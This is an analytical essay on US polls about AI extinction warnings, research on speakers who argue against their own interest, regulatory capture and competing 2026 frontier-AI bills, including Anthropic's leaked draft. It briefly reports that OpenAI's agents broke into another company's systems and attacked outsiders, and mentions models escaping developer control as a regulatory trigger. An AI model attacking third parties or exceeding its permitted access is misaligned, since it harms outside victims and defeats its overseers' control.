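Americans worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction ranked last. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most people did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They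 were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

### Sincere but not trusted

The Politico poll is unusual because it included a question about the warners' motives. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% said the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important. Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

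That conclusion treats sincerity and trust as the same thing. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings but have little or no trust in them. Those views are consistent, because an executive who really fears extinction and keeps building may look more dangerous than one who fakes the fear to sell a product.

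Pew Research Center asked a related question in November, after Anthropic had gone public. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders, fewer than for the other groups Pew asked about. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence that these leaders would act in the public's best interests and 29% had a fair amount.

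The public trusts scientists much more. Kikuchi (2026) reported in *Americans' confidence in scientists* that most Americans trust them to act in the public's best interests, though fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic. This matters for people in the dual role because many are both scientists and company leaders. Amodei trained as a physicist, and Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. An audience may receive the same warning differently depending on whether the journalist introduces the speaker as a scientist or a company leader.

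Warning the public does not seem to have earned executives much trust among young people. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine prominent figures to act responsibly on AI, and published the results in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 75% distrusted Amodei, the same share as for Google's Sundar Pichai. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Distrust was lowest for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, at 65%, and highest, at 81%, for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments.

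The young people surveyed distrusted Amodei slightly more than Huang, although Amodei had already spent years warning about AI and Huang had dismissed many such warnings. The comparison is rough, because some respondents may have distrusted a name they barely knew, and the survey came before Amodei's September essay. But it does not support the idea that warnings win executives the public's goodwill.

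In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, large majorities thought companies promote AI to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Many respondents therefore saw both self-interested and good motives.

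Distrust is milder in the one comparison that includes other countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

### What people want done

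Most Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but the size of the majority depends on the alternatives a question offers. Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. That question mentioned no downside to slowing. When the pollsters made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the world.

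In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competition with China.

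Support falls when the proposed remedy is a halt to AI development. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac, which offered four choices, found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. If Quinnipiac had offered only stopping or continuing, some of that 47% would probably have chosen to stop, so the two results may reflect the same opinions. Slowing down is close to what Amodei and Altman now say they want, though people who favor it may not trust them.

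People can also support a measure in a poll without caring about it enough to act. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

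The headline's "don't care" is harsh, because voters choosing two issues may be thinking about what politicians can do this year, and a person worried about rent and a sick parent can still fear AI. The low ranking still affects what a government will do, since politicians lose few votes by ignoring opinions that people hold but don't vote on.

Another obstacle is that people distrust the government that would have to enforce any rules. In the May CBS survey, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. In December 2025, Beacon Research and Shaw & Company Research asked 1,001 registered voters for Fox News who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Industry came first, even though companies are widely distrusted,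 because people who wanted government oversight were divided over which part of government should provide it.

### What the September polls cannot show

Most of these polls followed the September week in which Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Polls taken afterward cannot show on their own whether the warnings frightened the public, because that requires a comparison with what people would have thought without them.

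An earlier poll with the same question is a rough substitute for that comparison. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In September it was 53%. The share answering "more good" was 34% in both 2026 polls. The large rise came before the September warnings, and opinion barely changed after March.

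The warnings may still have had an effect. The question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction while continuing to find a chatbot useful at work. The average could also stay stable if the warnings alarmed some people and convinced others that the industry was exaggerating.

Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, a difference of nearly 4 points could be due to chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, reported growing concern. Whether opinion moved in September depends partly on the question asked.

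Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show whether the news raised concern either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of the followers thought AI harmful to society, compared with 25% of everyone else. With 69% of people following the news, the total would be about 39%, as Reuters/Ipsos found. These figures would fit if the news had raised concern by 20 points among those who saw it, but also if it had changed nobody's mind and people who already disliked AI were more inclined to read about it.

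OpenAI had revealed during the summer that its agents had broken into another company's systems, data centres had become an issue in the November elections, and people were worried about their jobs. Someone who became more afraid of AI in September may have been reacting to the break-in or to an electricity bill rather than to Coxon or Amodei.

Older polls show that belief in AI's dangers, distrust of tech executives and support for a slowdown were all common three years before the September warnings, which makes a sudden change in public opinion look less likely. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults on 9–15 May 2023, two weeks before company leaders signed the statement on extinction, 61% believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In July 2023 YouGov questioned 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence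 Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. Three in four thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate it and 72% preferred to slow it down, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). The questions differ from those of 2026, so the numbers don't form a trend.

The more visible change is in which party's voters are most worried. In the May 2023 poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. Between the two polls, Trump had returned to office, backed fast development of AI and played down the fears. Perhaps many voters follow politicians they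 already support and pay less attention to engineers they have never heard of. Two polls with different wording are not enough to prove this, but the possibility is a reason not to attribute every change in opinion to the people who build AI.

Pollsters also reach different kinds of people. Roser included only surveys that recruit respondents at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, though it weights its results to match the population. All five surveys Roser accepted found more Americans negative about AI than positive, so that result does not depend on opt-in panels.

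A better design would interview the same people before and after a warning. If unexpected news breaks during a poll, pollsters can also compare people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. Both methods would struggle to separate the effect of one warning from that of other news that week. Researchers can isolate that effect most reliably with an experiment that randomly assigns what people read.

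### Which warnings move people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Ryan Calo's objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. They reported the results in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

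The extinction headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Calo's argument, that ordinary readers have a fixed supply of worry. It does not address his concern that research money and lawmakers' attention are limited. A few headlines in a survey also cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

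Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked which warnings people find most compelling. On 20–21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. On average, each person saw every message about three times, alongside different messages. People had to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every one important.

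Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast a technology can grow and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test did not examine these explanations, and others also fit the result. For instance, people might have thought extinction less likely than losing a job.

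The method also ranks messages without measuring how much any of them changes opinion, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been highly persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its score considerably. Without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, the mental health theme would have had an average score. People who find a message compelling also may not write to their representative. The result suits the campaign that Trippenbach and colleagues had in mind, since they want the public to press for AI regulation and recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children.

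Together, the two experiments explain much of what the polls show. Warning people about extinction can make them more concerned about it, but they care more about immediate problems. This fits Jain's voters, who thought the end of humanity was likely but voted on other issues.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed American adults in the days after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI appeared. About six in ten agreed that reducing that risk should be a global priority, and about a quarter disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them expected it to do other harm. Others said that AI was not yet a threat or that people had it under control.

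These objections are mostly about priorities and likelihood. The executives' financial interests were not among the main reasons, even though the statement's most famous signatories ran the companies building the technology. Perhaps people had not thought about the signatories' motives in June 2023, or perhaps they didn't need to question those motives to reject a claim they already found unlikely. Trying to persuade them by proving that the warners are sincere would address an objection that few of them made.

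### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are more easily convinced by a speaker who seems to have something to lose. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts, which would make his own life harder.

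Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained the effect more fully in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Their participants read a political candidate's speech about a company polluting a river. Some learned beforehand that the candidate had a business background or a pro-business audience, and others that he had an environmentalist background or audience. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected him to say. They seemed to reason that if neither his background nor his audience could explain his position, the facts probably did.

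Eagly and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias that listeners look for. Speakers with a knowledge bias have a one-sided view of the facts because of their experience, though they may be honest. Speakers with a reporting bias know better but tell their audience what it wants to hear. People suspect AI executives of both. Someone who has spent ten years among colleagues who fear AI may have a knowledge bias towards alarm, and an executive who thinks investors like to hear about dangerously powerful products has a reason for a reporting bias.

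The effect depends on what listeners expect, so it is hard to predict for AI. An executive's warning, like the criminal's call for tougher courts, surprises people who assume that company bosses praise their products, while those who have heard that predictions of doom help sell AI see it as a sales tactic. The half of Americans who think the executives mean it and the quarter who call it marketing may have heard the same words and disagreed about whether executives gain or lose financially by giving such warnings.

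People also notice when speakers do not follow their own advice. In *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that Americans who read that a climate researcher used a lot of energy personally considered the researcher less credible and reported weaker intentions to save energy themselves. In a later study, the same team found that a communicator's carbon footprint also affected audience support for the policies the communicator advocated.

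This is the closest experimental parallel to the mixed signals from AI companies, since an executive who warns of extinction while training a stronger model resembles a climate researcher with a private jet. The comparison is imperfect because an executive who stops alone may lose the lead to a rival, while a researcher who flies less loses only some convenience. Listeners who accept competition as an excuse could forgive the executive's inconsistency. The researcher's flights also add very little to climate change, while the executive's next model may itself cause the harm the executive warns about.

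### Testing whether the profit matters

A direct test would keep the warning the same and change only what people know about the person giving it. The 2023 statement on extinction would suit this test because executives and university professors signed the same sentence. Researchers could show it to everyone and truthfully name a different signer to each group.

Six groups, chosen at random, would be enough to separate the main explanations:

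- people who read no warning;
- people who read that a professor with no stake in an AI company signed it;
- people who read that the head of an AI company signed it, with nothing about money;
- people who also read how the warning could cost the company sales or bring it new regulation;
- people who instead read how the warning could make the company's products seem more powerful;
- people who read that the company's head signed it and has since postponed a model.

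Everyone would then answer the same questions about how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the signer and whether they would support a slowdown. All three questions are essential because a stake might lower trust in the signer without changing belief in the danger. The researchers should also ask what people think the signer gains or loses by warning, to check that the descriptions worked.

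The fourth and fifth groups are the most informative. If Walster and Eagly's results apply here, people who learn that a warning could cost the company money should believe it more than people who learn that it could help sales. If both groups answer alike, the argument over whether doom is good marketing probably matters less to the public than to commentators. The last group would show whether an act of restraint makes a warning more convincing, or whether people think a six-week delay is too short to matter.

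The differences may be small, so the study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, when about half of people agree, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each group, or 9,400 in all. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A second interview a few weeks later would show whether any effect of reading a single sentence lasts, since people outside an experiment hear the warning repeatedly, along with news of new models.

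## How lawmakers have responded to warnings from the industry

Most Americans want the government to make AI companies more careful, but few lawmakers can judge a frontier model themselves. When a chief executive tells them that his own product could cause a catastrophe, supporters of regulation have an expert witness who is harder to dismiss than an activist, while opponents ask what he stands to gain. Committee staff writing a bill need someone to explain how companies train and test models, so they often call the company that gave the warning.

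The public hears AI companies' warnings but rarely sees how laws are drafted. The companies' requests in letters, meetings and draft bills are therefore a good check on their public statements.

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

OpenAI's requests have changed the most. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. The year before, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavy obligations under the AI Act the European Union was then drafting. Time magazine revealed the paper in June 2023. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

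The final EU AI Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with lighter duties, and added stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI was only one of many asking for that. The French and German governments wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups.

In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models. OpenAI had also proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025). OpenAI's models had become far more capable since 2023, so the danger Altman had described remained, but the new administration believed regulation could make the US lose a race with China.

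In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. It would have required developers of the models most expensive to train to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules. Elon Musk supported it, although it could have covered his own company. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it that September.

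OpenAI and Google fought the bill about fifteen months after their AI leaders signed the statement on extinction. People can sincerely fear a danger and still think a particular bill is bad, and some academics and members of Congress also disliked this one. Instead of opposing the bill, Anthropic asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue a company for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of these changes, which weakened the bill, and Dario Amodei then wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

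After the veto, state legislators turned from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's voluntary code or a federal safety agreement. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

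Meta's lobbying fits its public statements much better, because its leaders have mostly dismissed the danger and the company has mostly fought the rules. It refused to sign the European code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Meta also put $65 million into politics before the 2026 elections, then withdrew $25 million of it.

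Musk's position is less clear. The New Indian Express reported that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI called President Trump to try to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three companies. A few weeks later, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an essay that called for common standards across the industry.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which was the AI industry's main request. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic angered White House staff by urging members of Congress to vote against the ban. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ban without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed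 the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Amodei instead proposed a national transparency standard. Brennan and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that this could lead to a mild federal law written by companies and used to override stronger state laws. They pointed to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support while campaigners were trying to ban police from using the technology. Sixteen months after their warning, Anthropic was circulating a federal bill that would override state laws.

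### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI law on 16 October 2026, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require frontier companies to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, admit outside evaluators and keep their systems secure.

The argument was mostly about when the government could stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the draft bill, the danger would have to be imminent and threaten more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would still have to persuade a federal judge in Washington,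 and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The agents that attacked the start-up Hugging Face in the summer hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so the attack would not have met the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later challenged Amodei over Anthropic's record. Calvin found further obstacles. The department would have to show that only a halt would prevent the disaster, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. States would apparently lose their power to suspend a dangerous model. Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

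Eight states are already trying to use that power by suing OpenAI and asking for an order to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, Mowshowitz reported.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, compared the draft with the framework Anthropic had published in June. Anthropic had said in the framework that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, so by Anthropic's standard it should have left state law alone.

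Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said that other frontier companies had not offered as much. He suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still limit shutdown powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had grounds for such distrust, since the government had stopped using its technology in February and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper read the same clauses more harshly, concluding that the company was terrified of a government that could stop it at will.

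Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He added that some members of Congress would not pass a safety bill that left the states free to regulate. The draft also let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally, which Mowshowitz accepted as a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino promised to revise the text, but Mowshowitz was not satisfied because he thought a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

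Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, according to Mowshowitz. He may have listened to the critics, but the draft's approach had also become much harder to pass, because the November elections had given Democrats control of the next Congress and most Democrats oppose overriding state laws. The next bill text that Anthropic shares with Congress will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the apology.

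### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why an industry might want regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Governments can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help keep prices up. Butter producers, for instance, wanted to suppress margarine, and the American airline regulator, created in 1938, had never let a new major carrier start up.

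A few firms have much more at stake than any one customer. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms, each customer loses a dollar, too little to justify writing to Congress, while each firm gains $20 million, enough to justify hiring a team of lobbyists. The firms can also repay helpful politicians with campaign money.

The American Conservative applied this reasoning to Amodei's call for pacing. It argued that audits and licences would stifle young companies and that the real target might be cheap, freely downloadable open-source models, the equivalent of margarine in Stigler's example. It added that a coordinated slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken by a rival. The magazine called this a cartel and compared it with the American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could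 secretly undercut the others. It argued that Amodei's inspectors would similarly stop companies from secretly breaking the agreement.

A safety agreement among AI companies has the same structure as a cartel. In both, every member gains by cheating while the rest comply, so both need inspectors. Price-fixing takes money from customers and gives it to the members. A slowdown also makes customers wait longer for better models, but if the danger is real, it protects people who never bought the product. Whether an agreed slowdown is a cartel therefore depends largely on whether the warnings are true, which the theory of regulatory capture cannot settle.

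The magazine's claim about spending fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's losses were growing, so a pause in the AI race would have helped its finances. Anthropic was ahead in that race and had just had two profitable quarters.

American law already treats agreements between competitors with suspicion. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause with outside checks. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. A waiver that let companies discuss safety tests would be much harder to abuse than one that let them agree how much to spend or when to release products.

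David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the companies should "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, and he doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. He also argued that the companies already have a reason to be careful because they can be sued for harm their models cause. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, so he has a conflict of interest too.

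His challenge had some force, since Anthropic did delay its next model on its own eleven weeks later. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and lawsuits come only after the damage. The New Indian Express added that OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders, not customers. Customers can stop buying a product they consider unsafe, but the victims of this attack could not put pressure on OpenAI that way.

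### What the capture theory gets wrong

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules reliably protected large AI companies. The New Indian Express also remarked that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it, as the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic.

Stigler's theory still holds despite these objections if the companies want something other than strict rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a draft that combined safety duties with a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models. Two technology trade associations supported it. The union federation AFL-CIO and consumer groups such as Public Citizen attacked the override, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).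 The industry would have benefited most clearly from not having to follow fifty different sets of state rules, and this would have helped big and small companies alike. Regulatory capture in AI is thus more likely to produce a mild national law than a strict one that only the largest companies can survive.

Amodei responds to the charge by saying that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, disputes this. It points out that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's strongest models take about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. A threshold at about 1% of the computation used to train the strongest models could catch many smaller developers.

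Anthropic's June framework sets financial thresholds as well as one for computing power. Its rules apply only to developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A university or small start-up would meet neither financial threshold, but a start-up that had raised billions and was spending them on training would be covered before it sold anything.

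### Who would pay under one bill

The Great American AI Act set two revenue thresholds. "Frontier developers" needed more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while state laws set no minimum for that group. "Large frontier developers", which had the main duties, needed more than $500 million. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in this second group.

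Suppose the lighter duties cost $2 million a year and the full ones $20 million. These costs and the first three companies below are invented. Anthropic's revenue is its third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion multiplied by four.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost of the rules | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $40 million | nothing | 0% |
| Small frontier developer | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
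| Challenger | $600 million | $20 million | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | $67 billion | $20 million | 0.03% |

The start-up pays nothing, so the claim that such rules kill new companies is wrong for this draft. But the challenger pays a share of its revenue more than 100 times as large as Anthropic's. Even if Anthropic's bill were ten times bigger because it has more models to test, it would pay only 0.3% of its revenue. The burden falls hardest on a company that has just grown large enough to compete, which is the company an incumbent would most like to slow. Legislators could fix much of this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

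Rules that delay companies, such as the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei proposes before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, affect competition differently from rules that raise costs. If the wait applies only to models more capable than any that exist, the leader alone has to wait, so the gap narrows. If it applies whenever a company beats its own previous model, every company waits and the ranking stays the same. Anthropic would gain much more from the second version, so lawmakers should look closely at which comparison a bill uses.

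### How governments answered in September

President Trump responded within two days of Amodei's first pacing essay. On 14 September he asked when "in the History of Business" the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. A day earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

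Industries have asked for regulation many times, as Stigler's theory predicts. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Rivals called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to catch up.

But those companies expected to do well under the rules, while Trump described rules that would ruin the people asking for them. If he was right, the executives were speaking against their own interest, which is a reason to believe them. If the rules would cost them little, the request may be selfish, but the rules would not threaten the industry. Trump's argument assumes that the executives were insincere in asking for rules that would ruin them, and it is hard to see why they would do that.

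Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Those shares would probably lose value in a slowdown.

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the President with a narrower claim. Truthout reported that he said the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. He had already warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

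The Chinese government questioned the motive behind the warnings more than it disputed the danger. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Hot Air. The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. That reading has some basis, since Amodei proposed to cooperate with China on safety while cutting off its supply of advanced chips. Yet China's AI safety framework also warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement.

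Both governments then did more than these statements suggested. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended evaluators inside AI companies. Its "SI Force" has given frontier companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

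The administration had begun to shift before any of the September warnings. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable change in officials' statements and actions to April, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do to computer security. Officials had dismissed such risks for months. A model that could find flaws in widely used software seems to have persuaded them more than essays about extinction did, perhaps because they could check the flaws.

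Congress did almost nothing at first. The House had one week left before its election break. Members had already proposed requiring companies to be able to shut their models down, federal guidelines for tracking AI agents, and a permanent ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a December floor vote on a package built from the Great American AI Act. The act's safety provisions had moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he and Trahan introduced in July.

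### The bills in December 2026

By 4 December lawmakers had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, and Maloy's support made it the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

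All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei's five principles, published four days earlier, address many of the same topics: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

| | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
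| Who checks the models | Government or licensed outside bodies, with evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | Can block release, training and internal use | Can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Can block release and order emergency halts |
| Limits on pace | A 60 to 90 day wait, plus safety requirements at set levels of capability | None directly | None directly | Regulator can cap growth in capabilities |
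| Stronger state laws | Survive in most areas | Survive | Survive | Survive |

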